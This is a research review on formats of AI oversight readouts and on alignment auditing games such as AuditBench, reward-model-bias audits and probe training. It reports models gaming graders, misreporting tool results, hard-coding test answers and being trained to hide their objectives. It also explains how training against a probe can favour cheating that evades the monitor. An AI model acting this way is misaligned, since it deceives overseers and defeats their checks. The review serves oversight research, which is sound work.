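Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies, and covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both measure effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

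| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of giving an explanation | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people perform better with AI help than without it, but the combination performs worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence didn't make a significant difference either.

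Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Nobody can read an activation unaided, so an overseer's ability to overrule a readout depends on how well they understand the transcript.

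The newer finding in favour of explanations warrants caution. It comes from one of several exploratory comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct its *p*-value of 0.002 for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without. In addition, the finding is about how much better people do with the AI than alone. If the AI is usually right, explanations can produce such gains just by making people accept its advice more often, as happened in Bansal and colleagues' study when the AI was right. The gains therefore don't show that explanations help people notice the AI's mistakes.

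Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. In oversight, a probe might select transcripts and people might judge them without being shown a verdict to approve. This finding is exploratory too, and only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone.

### "Likely", 0.70 and two kinds of alarm

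An oversight tool can express its confidence in words or numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research suggesting that words often feel more natural to people, while numbers are usually more precise and less ambiguous. People interpret probability words differently, but according to research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), their interpretations of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" overlap enough for these words to serve as a standard scale. People follow official definitions less consistently for negative words such as "unlikely". Language models interpret probability words roughly as people do, but prior beliefs about a statement distort the models' interpretations more than people's.

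Even modest differences in how readers interpret a word can matter near a threshold. In the earlier example, the overseer should halt a safety test if the probability that it is spoiled exceeds two thirds. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% would continue, and one who takes it to mean 75% would halt. Printing the word's intended range beside it should reduce such disagreements, but may not settle the decision. In *Loss of Oversight*, "likely" means 55 to 75%, which includes two thirds, so the overseer would still need the number.

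People can also misread numbers, especially scores that look like probabilities but aren't. Zhang and colleagues stated confidence as "times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. An oversight tool could also report frequencies. For example, if 1 in 10,000 edits is a cheat, a score of 0.91 could mean that about 1 in 1,000 edits with that score is a cheat. Reporting that frequency would probably mislead fewer people than reporting only the score.

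The format of an alarm matters most when real events are rare. The monitor described earlier raises 90 true and 9,999 false alarms per million transcripts. Suppose it marked the alarms with the highest scores in red, and these covered 60 bad transcripts and 100 harmless ones. Reviewers with time for 160 transcripts could read all the red ones and find 60 bad ones. If every alarm looked the same and they picked 160 at random, they would find one or two. The same probe can produce these graded alarms if its high scores are more reliable than its low ones.

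The income experiment suggests that people would use the grades, since they relied more on the model when its confidence was high. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave people equal numbers of cases at each level of confidence, whereas nearly all of a monitor's alarms may be false. Without grades, reviewers would soon have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. One participant in the book review task stopped taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers. That participant learned the correct answer after every review, but an overseer who dismisses a real alarm may never find out that it was real.

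### An experiment with model internals

No published experiment appears to have asked people to audit a model from its internals while varying only the format of the readout. Auditing games, in which human teams look for planted problems, compare tools or levels of access, so they can't separate the effect of the format from that of the information it presents.

The closest comparison, *ReTrace* (2025), tests displays of a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. It presents the reasoning as raw text, a timeline or a diagram of nested blocks. People judged the model's answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the diagram. The questions were few and easy, so the study can't show which display is best for harder judgements.

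Interfaces for such an experiment already exist. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that shows a verdict on whether AI wrote a text, along with the SAE features that most influenced the verdict. Each feature has a label, a score for the label's quality, its effect on the verdict, and counts of how often it occurs in human and AI texts. The interface also highlights the words that activate each feature. These details should make a bad label easier to catch than in a plain list of labels and strengths. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations work particularly well when people ask for them or are surprised by something. A tool could therefore show the coding agent's overseer a score first and the written explanation on request.

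Until someone runs the experiment, overseers have to rely on findings from other tasks. It seems safe to assume that a fluent explanation can make a false readout more convincing, since researchers have found this effect with reviews, logic problems and factual questions. Explanations that are quick to check should also help, at least for claims about the transcript.

The effects in these studies are unlikely to be the same size in AI oversight. People judging a loan or a medical case can form an opinion from the case itself, and the outcome may eventually show who was right. An overseer may have no independent opinion about an agent's intentions, and later events may never reveal them. Overseers might therefore rely on readouts more than these participants relied on advice. However, most participants were crowd workers, who took about 17 seconds to judge a review, while a professional auditor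 may have weeks and several tools. In the 2026 analysis, crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other people did. The AI's errors in the maze study were also random, whereas an overseer may face a model whose training has made its misbehaviour hard to detect.

A direct test would use models with planted goals, so that researchers know the right answer. Participants would see the same transcripts with a score, a feature list, a written explanation, a structured claim or no readout. Some readouts would have to be wrong. Researchers would have to count separately how often people accept right and wrong readouts, because an average can hide the kind of trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found.

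Such a test would have to be fairly large. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judgements needed per format is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If people accept 50% of wrong readouts in one format and 40% in another, a study needs about 385 judgements of wrong readouts per format to detect the difference. If only a tenth of the readouts are wrong, participants would have to make about 3,850 judgements per format. The study would need even more if each person judges several readouts, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

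## Which formats help auditors find a hidden problem?

Written explanations have generally helped auditors more than feature lists have, but nearly all the evidence comes from models with planted problems. In the largest comparison, auditors did best with tools that don't read activations.

Researchers test auditing tools with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team can grade the auditors because it knows the answer, which nobody does in a real audit.

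### Chocolate in the omelette

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game about reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not practised on. The researchers concluded that it was aiming for high scores, since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

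Four teams of people investigated the model. After a while they learned one of its odd behaviours, and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded could all search the model's training data, where they found the documents about reward models. The fourth team could not search the data, and failed.

In the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until it found one that responded to descriptions of reward-model errors. This may not show that the SAE extracted a secret from the model, because Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as easily by using the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

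The SAE was more useful when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for such a recipe returns other recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But the features active while the model was writing the recipe included some about reward-model errors, and by switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Only four teams took part, so Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about which approach is best.

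### Agents in place of human teams

People can play each auditing game only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with language models that can use tools. It reports that a single agent won the reward-model game in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

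In these games, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE worked mainly as an elaborate search engine. A real problem may not be described in any training documents.

In May 2026 Anthropic made the game harder by training both an NLA and an SAE on general text only. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won in 12 to 15% of runs. Those without one won in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

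In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of the response, which described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases". The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the game. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for reward-model bias. The format may be part of the reason, since a written explanation can combine familiar words to express an idea missing from the SAE's dictionary.

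Agents with an NLA still failed in about six runs out of seven, however. The NLA helped them name the cause, but they didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It also didn't help when the agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the made-up documents, because they found these almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

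The test may also have favoured the NLA slightly. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it might have drawn on its own knowledge of the made-up documents, just as the verbalizers tested by Li and colleagues drew on their knowledge of invented facts. This makes little difference to winning the game, since an auditor could copy a real model in the same way, but it makes the explanations weaker evidence about any particular activation. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules after finding that the earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but it helps reports based on an NLA.

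A low success rate per run can still be useful if the auditor can do many runs. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%. The auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need a way to recognise a right one.

### Secret words and risky advice

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on four auditing tasks. In three of them, the audited model had a secret. One model hinted at a word without ever saying it, another used what it had learned about the user's gender but denied knowing it, and a third silently followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. The oracle received the model's activations and one direct question. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time,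 compared with 52%. It also beat the best method that uses only prompts on two of the three tasks.

The fourth task used models fine-tuned on bad advice, for example about investments. The oracle described how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations, and an auditing agent used the description to guess what was different about the model. The average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as for a specialised tool that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the advice but did not recognise that the model was misaligned. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

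These are good results for a tool that needs only a question, but someone who asks the oracle for a model's secret word already knows that the model has one. The fourth task is closer to a real audit because the oracle was asked only to describe what was happening in the text. On that task, it only matched the existing tool.

### Good evidence that agents don't use

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess by showing them answers that kept the behaviour secret and, for some models, also penalising confessions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could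 chat with the model and use one extra tool, and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which reads activations, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each tool, a helper model writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue, for example as plain text outside the chat format.

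Five other tools worked on activations. Three were readouts: an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. The other two change the activations and show how the model's answers change. The table gives their average effect compared with chat alone:

| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet answers only | +6.7 points |
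| Demonstrations | Discreet answers only | Roughly none |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

These averages slightly understate how well the readouts did because they include a tool that pushes the model towards honesty. That tool cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models often produced false confessions under it, and the agent pursued them as leads. The oracle did best of the readouts, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

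Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. When researchers had planted this behaviour with documents and trained the model on discreet answers, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle. With two of the tools that use a helper model, it succeeded in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without making the agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, agents with a tool for making the model continue plain text never used it in two thirds of runs. In other cases, the tool's output distracted the agent. Agents that received summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have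 found.

An agent could also have the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One audited model hard-coded the answers to tests it couldn't pass honestly. The SAE features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hard-coded answers. The agent, a fairly small model, failed to infer the behaviour from a list of topics, though a more capable one might succeed.

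Raw output from the SAE and the oracle was also too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. The results therefore depend on the filters as well as the formats.

### How much depends on the planting?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools succeed only because researchers plant behaviours in an unusually visible way. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that versions of a model showed the same habit about equally often, but the success of oracles and other tools still varied greatly with the training method. The habit was often harder to detect when the researchers blended it into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. It was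 often much harder still to detect when they passed it to a second model by training that model on the first one's answers.

Planting a habit can also make the tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 of the submarine, baking and food models, the logit lens revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Success in a game could therefore overstate or understate how well a tool would work in a real audit, and it isn't obvious which is more common. These experiments used models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, so the size of either effect in a large model is unknown.

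### Problems nobody planted

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying odd behaviours that arise on their own. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of them and tested edits to the prompts to find the causes. For example, the input names in a function called randomNum(max, min) misled the model Gemma 3 27B. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs a and b.

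Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and had to estimate how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, but none of the three improved its predictions. The tools didn't help two other predictor models either, and a night of automated attempts to improve how the agent used them didn't change the result.

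The readouts did influence the predictions, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel the benefit. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, without connecting them. An advantage of sentences over feature lists is that they can state a cause, but the NLA's output did so explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

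Most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices and involved nothing hidden. Auditors more often want to know what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was breaking a rule. Even so, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until someone tests them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which Anthropic's researchers tested the NLA's explanations. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly described the user's first language as really being Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations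 referred to that language well before the reply began, and almost never to other foreign languages.

The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports the hypothesis, although retraining the model without those examples would have tested it more directly.

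In the other case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

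An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supports the explanation of where 491 came from. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model read the problem, outweighed one for the tool's 92. The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

In both cases, researchers got a hypothesis from the text and tested it with a different method. Feature lists were useful for testing, though they had been poor at suggesting causes in the auditing game. But both cases were successes, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that most such case studies don't include an investigator who reads only the transcript, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed.

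### Is it the format that helps?

The tools in these games differ in much more than format. In *AuditBench*, the oracle read layer 40 and the SAE read layer 50. Oracles and NLAs also do some of the interpreting that a feature list leaves to the auditor. A fairer test would present the same findings in both formats. For example, a language model could rewrite the SAE's lists as prose without adding anything. None of these games included a structured claim or a probe score, and training a probe would require examples of the hidden problem.

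Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more of these differences in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used some of those facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, inferred the rule, and used it to predict further decisions. The agent and its instructions were the same for every tool.

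For models that gave truthful reasons for their decisions, no tool did better than asking the model. When the models gave false reasons or none, numerical scores for each fact's influence on the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Numbers did better than words here, but the two also differed in what they measured. The scores tracked which facts drove the decision, while most of the other readouts mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what their values were.

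Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's decision in a new case *X*, *D* the decisions the agent has already seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the tool's output. For an ideal agent,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

with the information in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. If the tool only repeats what the agent could learn from the examples and the explanation, the gain is zero. By the same formula, a gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.007 bits per decision. That is very little, so a short readout could be enough if it contained the right information.

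Most of the auditors here were language models, which can read thousands of lines without tiring but may miss a hint that a person would follow up. In the only game with human auditors, which had four teams, training data mattered more than any readout. Counting only successful audits also wouldn't show whether fluent explanations had persuaded people of false claims.

Nearly every model in these games also had something to find, so an auditor who always suspected a problem would almost always be right. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) blind-tested two harmless models alongside three that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. Two harmless models are too few to establish a false alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused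 half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

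## What happens to each format when a model is trained against it?

If developers reward a model for a good readout, they may get a better readout without better behaviour. Suppose the coding agent's developers subtract points whenever the cheating probe gives a high score. The agent may learn to repair functions properly, or it may learn to cheat in ways that keep the score low. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

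### Gaming, selection and leakage

A model games a readout deliberately if it represents the grader and acts to mislead it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a possible case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The instructions forbade macros, but the model used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote this. Deliberately gaming a probe would presumably be harder, since the model would have to control its own activations, not just add a line to a script.

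A model can also act on a grading signal without mentioning it. The same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the NLA's explanations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, which made odd answers more common. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the result didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

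Selection during training requires no such intention. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, points out that if a form of deception that escapes a probe arises by chance, the reward will make it more common. For a simple illustration, suppose that passing the tests earns the coding agent 1 point and a high probe score costs it 1 point. Cheating always passes the tests. An honest repair passes half the time on hard tasks and always on easy ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by e^(average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After ten rounds, the shares are:

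| Behaviour | At the start | After training on hard tasks | After training on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 60% | 28.8% | 98.4% |
| Cheating with a high probe score | 39% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Cheating with a low probe score | 1% | 71.1% | 1.6% |

When the agent is trained against the probe, the alarms almost disappear on both easy and hard tasks. Cheating falls from 40% to under 2% on easy tasks but rises to 71% on hard ones. Training against the probe is therefore much safer when the agent has an easy honest way to earn the reward, but the probe's scores don't show whether it has one.

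Leakage occurs when a readout influences training even though nobody meant to reward it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on an alignment evaluation in a narrow way, so the result no longer reflects how it behaves in similar situations. The update warns that this can happen without direct training on the evaluation if developers repeatedly adjust the training and check the result.

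Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model that all behave equally badly, and their average deception scores differ only through random noise. If the team picks the version with the lowest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the model will look better than it is. Testing it on new transcripts would expose this error. But if a version scores low because the probe happens to work poorly on its activations, it will probably score low on new transcripts too.

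Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview against monitoring of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters that could see earlier models' reasoning had screened some of the training data, and a technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats such repeated errors as a failure of the company's development process. The brokerage Webull reports that Anthropic estimated at least 2.7% of episodes were affected for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These errors exposed reasoning text, but a similar mistake could connect a probe to the reward.

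Anthropic thought there was little risk that Mythos Preview was Goodharting its alignment evaluations. Its February risk report had also found "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic dismisses the problem too easily, because developers who know what they will measure are likely to optimize for it. He says that Claude raised the same concern when it reviewed the report.

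Training can also affect readouts that it didn't use. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding a model only for safe-looking outputs can make its written reasoning look safe too. Something similar may happen to activations. In *AuditBench*, the tools that work on activations helped less with models that researchers had penalised for confessing, although nobody had trained those models against the tools.

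### What does each format hold fixed?

After training, an overseer can look for changes in whatever the readout doesn't hold fixed. The table assumes that the tool itself stays the same while the model changes:

| Format | What stays fixed | What could go wrong | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The probe's weights | The information moves to other directions | Train a new probe on the new model |
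| Feature list | The dictionary and its labels | The information moves into the remainder | Measure the remainder and train a new SAE |
| Written explanation | The verbalizer | The text stays fluent but becomes less accurate | Compare its claims with known facts |
| Structured claim | The definition of the claim | The model changes in a way the definition doesn't cover | Run an experiment that could refute the claim |

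If a linear probe has weights *w* and training changes an activation by Δ, the probe's score stays the same whenever *w*·Δ = 0. An activation of 5,000 numbers can therefore change in 4,999 independent directions without affecting the score. If the old probe stops separating cheating from honest edits but a new one can, the information has moved but is still readable. The new probe's labels should come from events, such as failures on hidden tests, because labels from the old probe would repeat its mistakes.

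A feature list's remainder gives some warning. If the SAE reproduces the new model's activations much less well than the old model's, the list has become less complete. But the features can also be a poor target from the start. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot controller whose SAE features were associated with success. Choosing the actions with the highest feature-based reward, without retraining the controller, greatly raised that reward but didn't make the robot succeed more often.

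For written explanations, a fall in the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as happened with the fine-tuned Llama model, is a warning sign, like a growing remainder. A stable FVE is less reassuring, because false text can still support a good reconstruction.

A structured claim is the easiest to test outside the activations because its meaning is explicit. But an explicit definition also covers only a narrow range of behaviour. If developers penalise the intention to pass a test without repairing the function, the agent might learn to repair only the cases that the test covers. The definition may not count that as cheating, so the overseer could miss the problem even if the claim is accurate.

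### Hidden codes in NLA text

Even if the audited model never changes, an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, because their training rewards good reconstruction. For example, the order of the verbalizer's paragraphs might carry information about the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by changing the explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. A paraphrase should preserve most of the information carried by ordinary meaning but break a code that depends on exact words or their order. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French each reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training.

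Removing contradictory claims or shortening the explanation to two or three sentences did much more damage, and the effect of both changes may have grown late in training. Both delete information that a reader could have used, so the researchers don't count the losses as clear evidence of a code. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs.

The tests would miss a code in the meaning of the claims, such as a consistent swap of "copyright" and "trademark", because a paraphrase or a French translation would keep the wrong concept. To find such a code, overseers would have to check the claims against the transcript where they can.

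The researchers think that enough optimisation would probably produce hidden codes, though they haven't seen this in their runs. In early experiments without the warm start on readable summaries, some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. Copying the input is another possible shortcut, since it would also help the reconstructor. The explanations sometimes quote the input exactly, but at under 500 tokens they are too short to reproduce the long passages used in training.

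These tests applied training pressure only to the NLA and kept the audited model frozen, so they can't show what would happen if developers rewarded the audited model for producing reassuring explanations.

### Should developers train on internal readouts?

Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process behind that output or on tools for examining the process. Developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Byrnes quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making an earlier version of the argument, that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds favours better thoughts but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

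Byrnes thinks this is right for ordinary training of language models, but defends research on a different design, based on a theory of the human brain. In this theory, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Believing a friend is suffering can trigger an innate reaction that changes what we want without directly changing the belief. In an AI built this way, a tool that read only the beliefs would therefore keep working while its output shaped the desires. Language models aren't known to have this separation. Byrnes accepts that selection could still favour undetected deception, and doesn't claim the design would be safe.

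*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) is more open to training on readouts. It notes that all alignment training already relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of an answer. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody yet knows. The essay tentatively recommends using some stand-ins for training and saving others for evaluation. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* adds that editing a model's goals directly is so hard that any practical use of its internals will probably involve training.

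Both sides accept that naive training against a readout can make the readout unreliable without changing the behaviour. They disagree about whether better methods can avoid this. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire tested one such method in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained the model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to judge which claims were false, and the researchers trained probes to predict its judgments. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and that score became part of the reward.

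The probes that supplied the reward read a frozen copy of the original model, not the model in training. If *x* is the text that the model writes and *f* is the probe, the two possible rewards are

frozen copy: *f*(*h*_0(*x*)); model in training: *f*(*h*_θ(*x*)).

Training changes the text *x* and the activations *h*_θ, but it can't change the function *h*_0. When the probe reads the frozen copy, the model can raise its reward only by writing different text. This rules out activations shifting to suit the probe, although the model could still learn to write text that the probe overrates. The method resembles Byrnes's design in that the reward doesn't change the part that the tool reads.

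The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of the reduction came from detecting and correcting them while the model was writing. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and with its corrections inserted into the text. The main advantage of the probes was their low cost. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded everything.

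Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had found an easy way to score well on the probes. When it wrote without interruptions, the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Most benchmark scores barely changed. The reward probes selected successful corrections about equally often whether they used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, though the researchers checked this in only one training run.

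These results are good evidence that using a readout as a reward doesn't always make it unreliable. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a model usually has no incentive to conceal an error about a birthplace. Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers. If it regularly marked a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn the same mistake and the final evaluation would miss it.

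Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes choosing what a model learns from each example. If a training text solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang, developers could keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Goodfire reports that when the directions for pirate slang are deleted from the update, the model still learns the slang in another way, but that other methods have worked so far. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* accepts that this differs from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to protect the tools.

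For now, the evidence better supports research on models that nobody will deploy than training a frontier model this way. Developers can check a hallucinated birthplace with a web search, but if a frontier model learned to hide an intention from the only tool that could detect it, they might have no comparable way to find out.

### Held-out readouts and agreement between formats

A held-out readout is one that developers keep out of training to use as a test. Suppose one in five models has a hidden problem, and a readout flags 90% of those models and 10% of the sound ones. If a model passes, the probability that it has a problem falls from 20% to 2.7%. But if developers have trained every model until it passes, whether or not it has a problem, the probability stays at 20%. They can keep the test useful by discarding a flagged model and starting again independently, but that may be very expensive.

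Anthropic uses a less strict separation. It treats audits and monitoring as a test set. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it, then develop a solution using that evaluation and training data from a third source. The test set still affects training, because it determines which problems staff try to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also mentions a classifier for training environments that the company modified to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

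Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserving slower ones, such as activation oracles, for testing. It warns that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one might defeat several. It is more hopeful about oracles because they can detect more complicated patterns. But that flexibility also lets oracles make inferences of their own.

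Agreement between formats is most useful when they make different mistakes. If two readouts each miss 10% of bad cases, 1% of bad cases will get past both when their errors are independent, and 10% will when they miss the same cases. Agreement can also be too general to confirm a specific claim. A broad SAE feature for deception would be consistent with an NLA's explanation that the agent is hiding a bug from the user, but wouldn't confirm the details.

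Disagreement between two oversight tools after training can be more informative than agreement. Suppose developers train the coding agent against the cheating probe, and its typical score for edits to test files falls from 0.91 to 0.05. If a held-out NLA still describes attempts to hide bugs, the overseer should suspect that training changed the score more than it changed the agent. If the descriptions change too, the agent may have improved, or both tools may have stopped working. Hidden tests of the repaired functions would help distinguish these possibilities, if the developers had also kept those tests out of training.

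## How do laboratories combine the formats today?

OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with scores, then uses text for the cases that look suspicious. Anthropic has published tools that divide the work in much the same way, with probes for live traffic and written explanations for investigations. Using scores first saves a great deal of computation, but nobody may look at a case that never gets a high score.

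### OpenAI's layers

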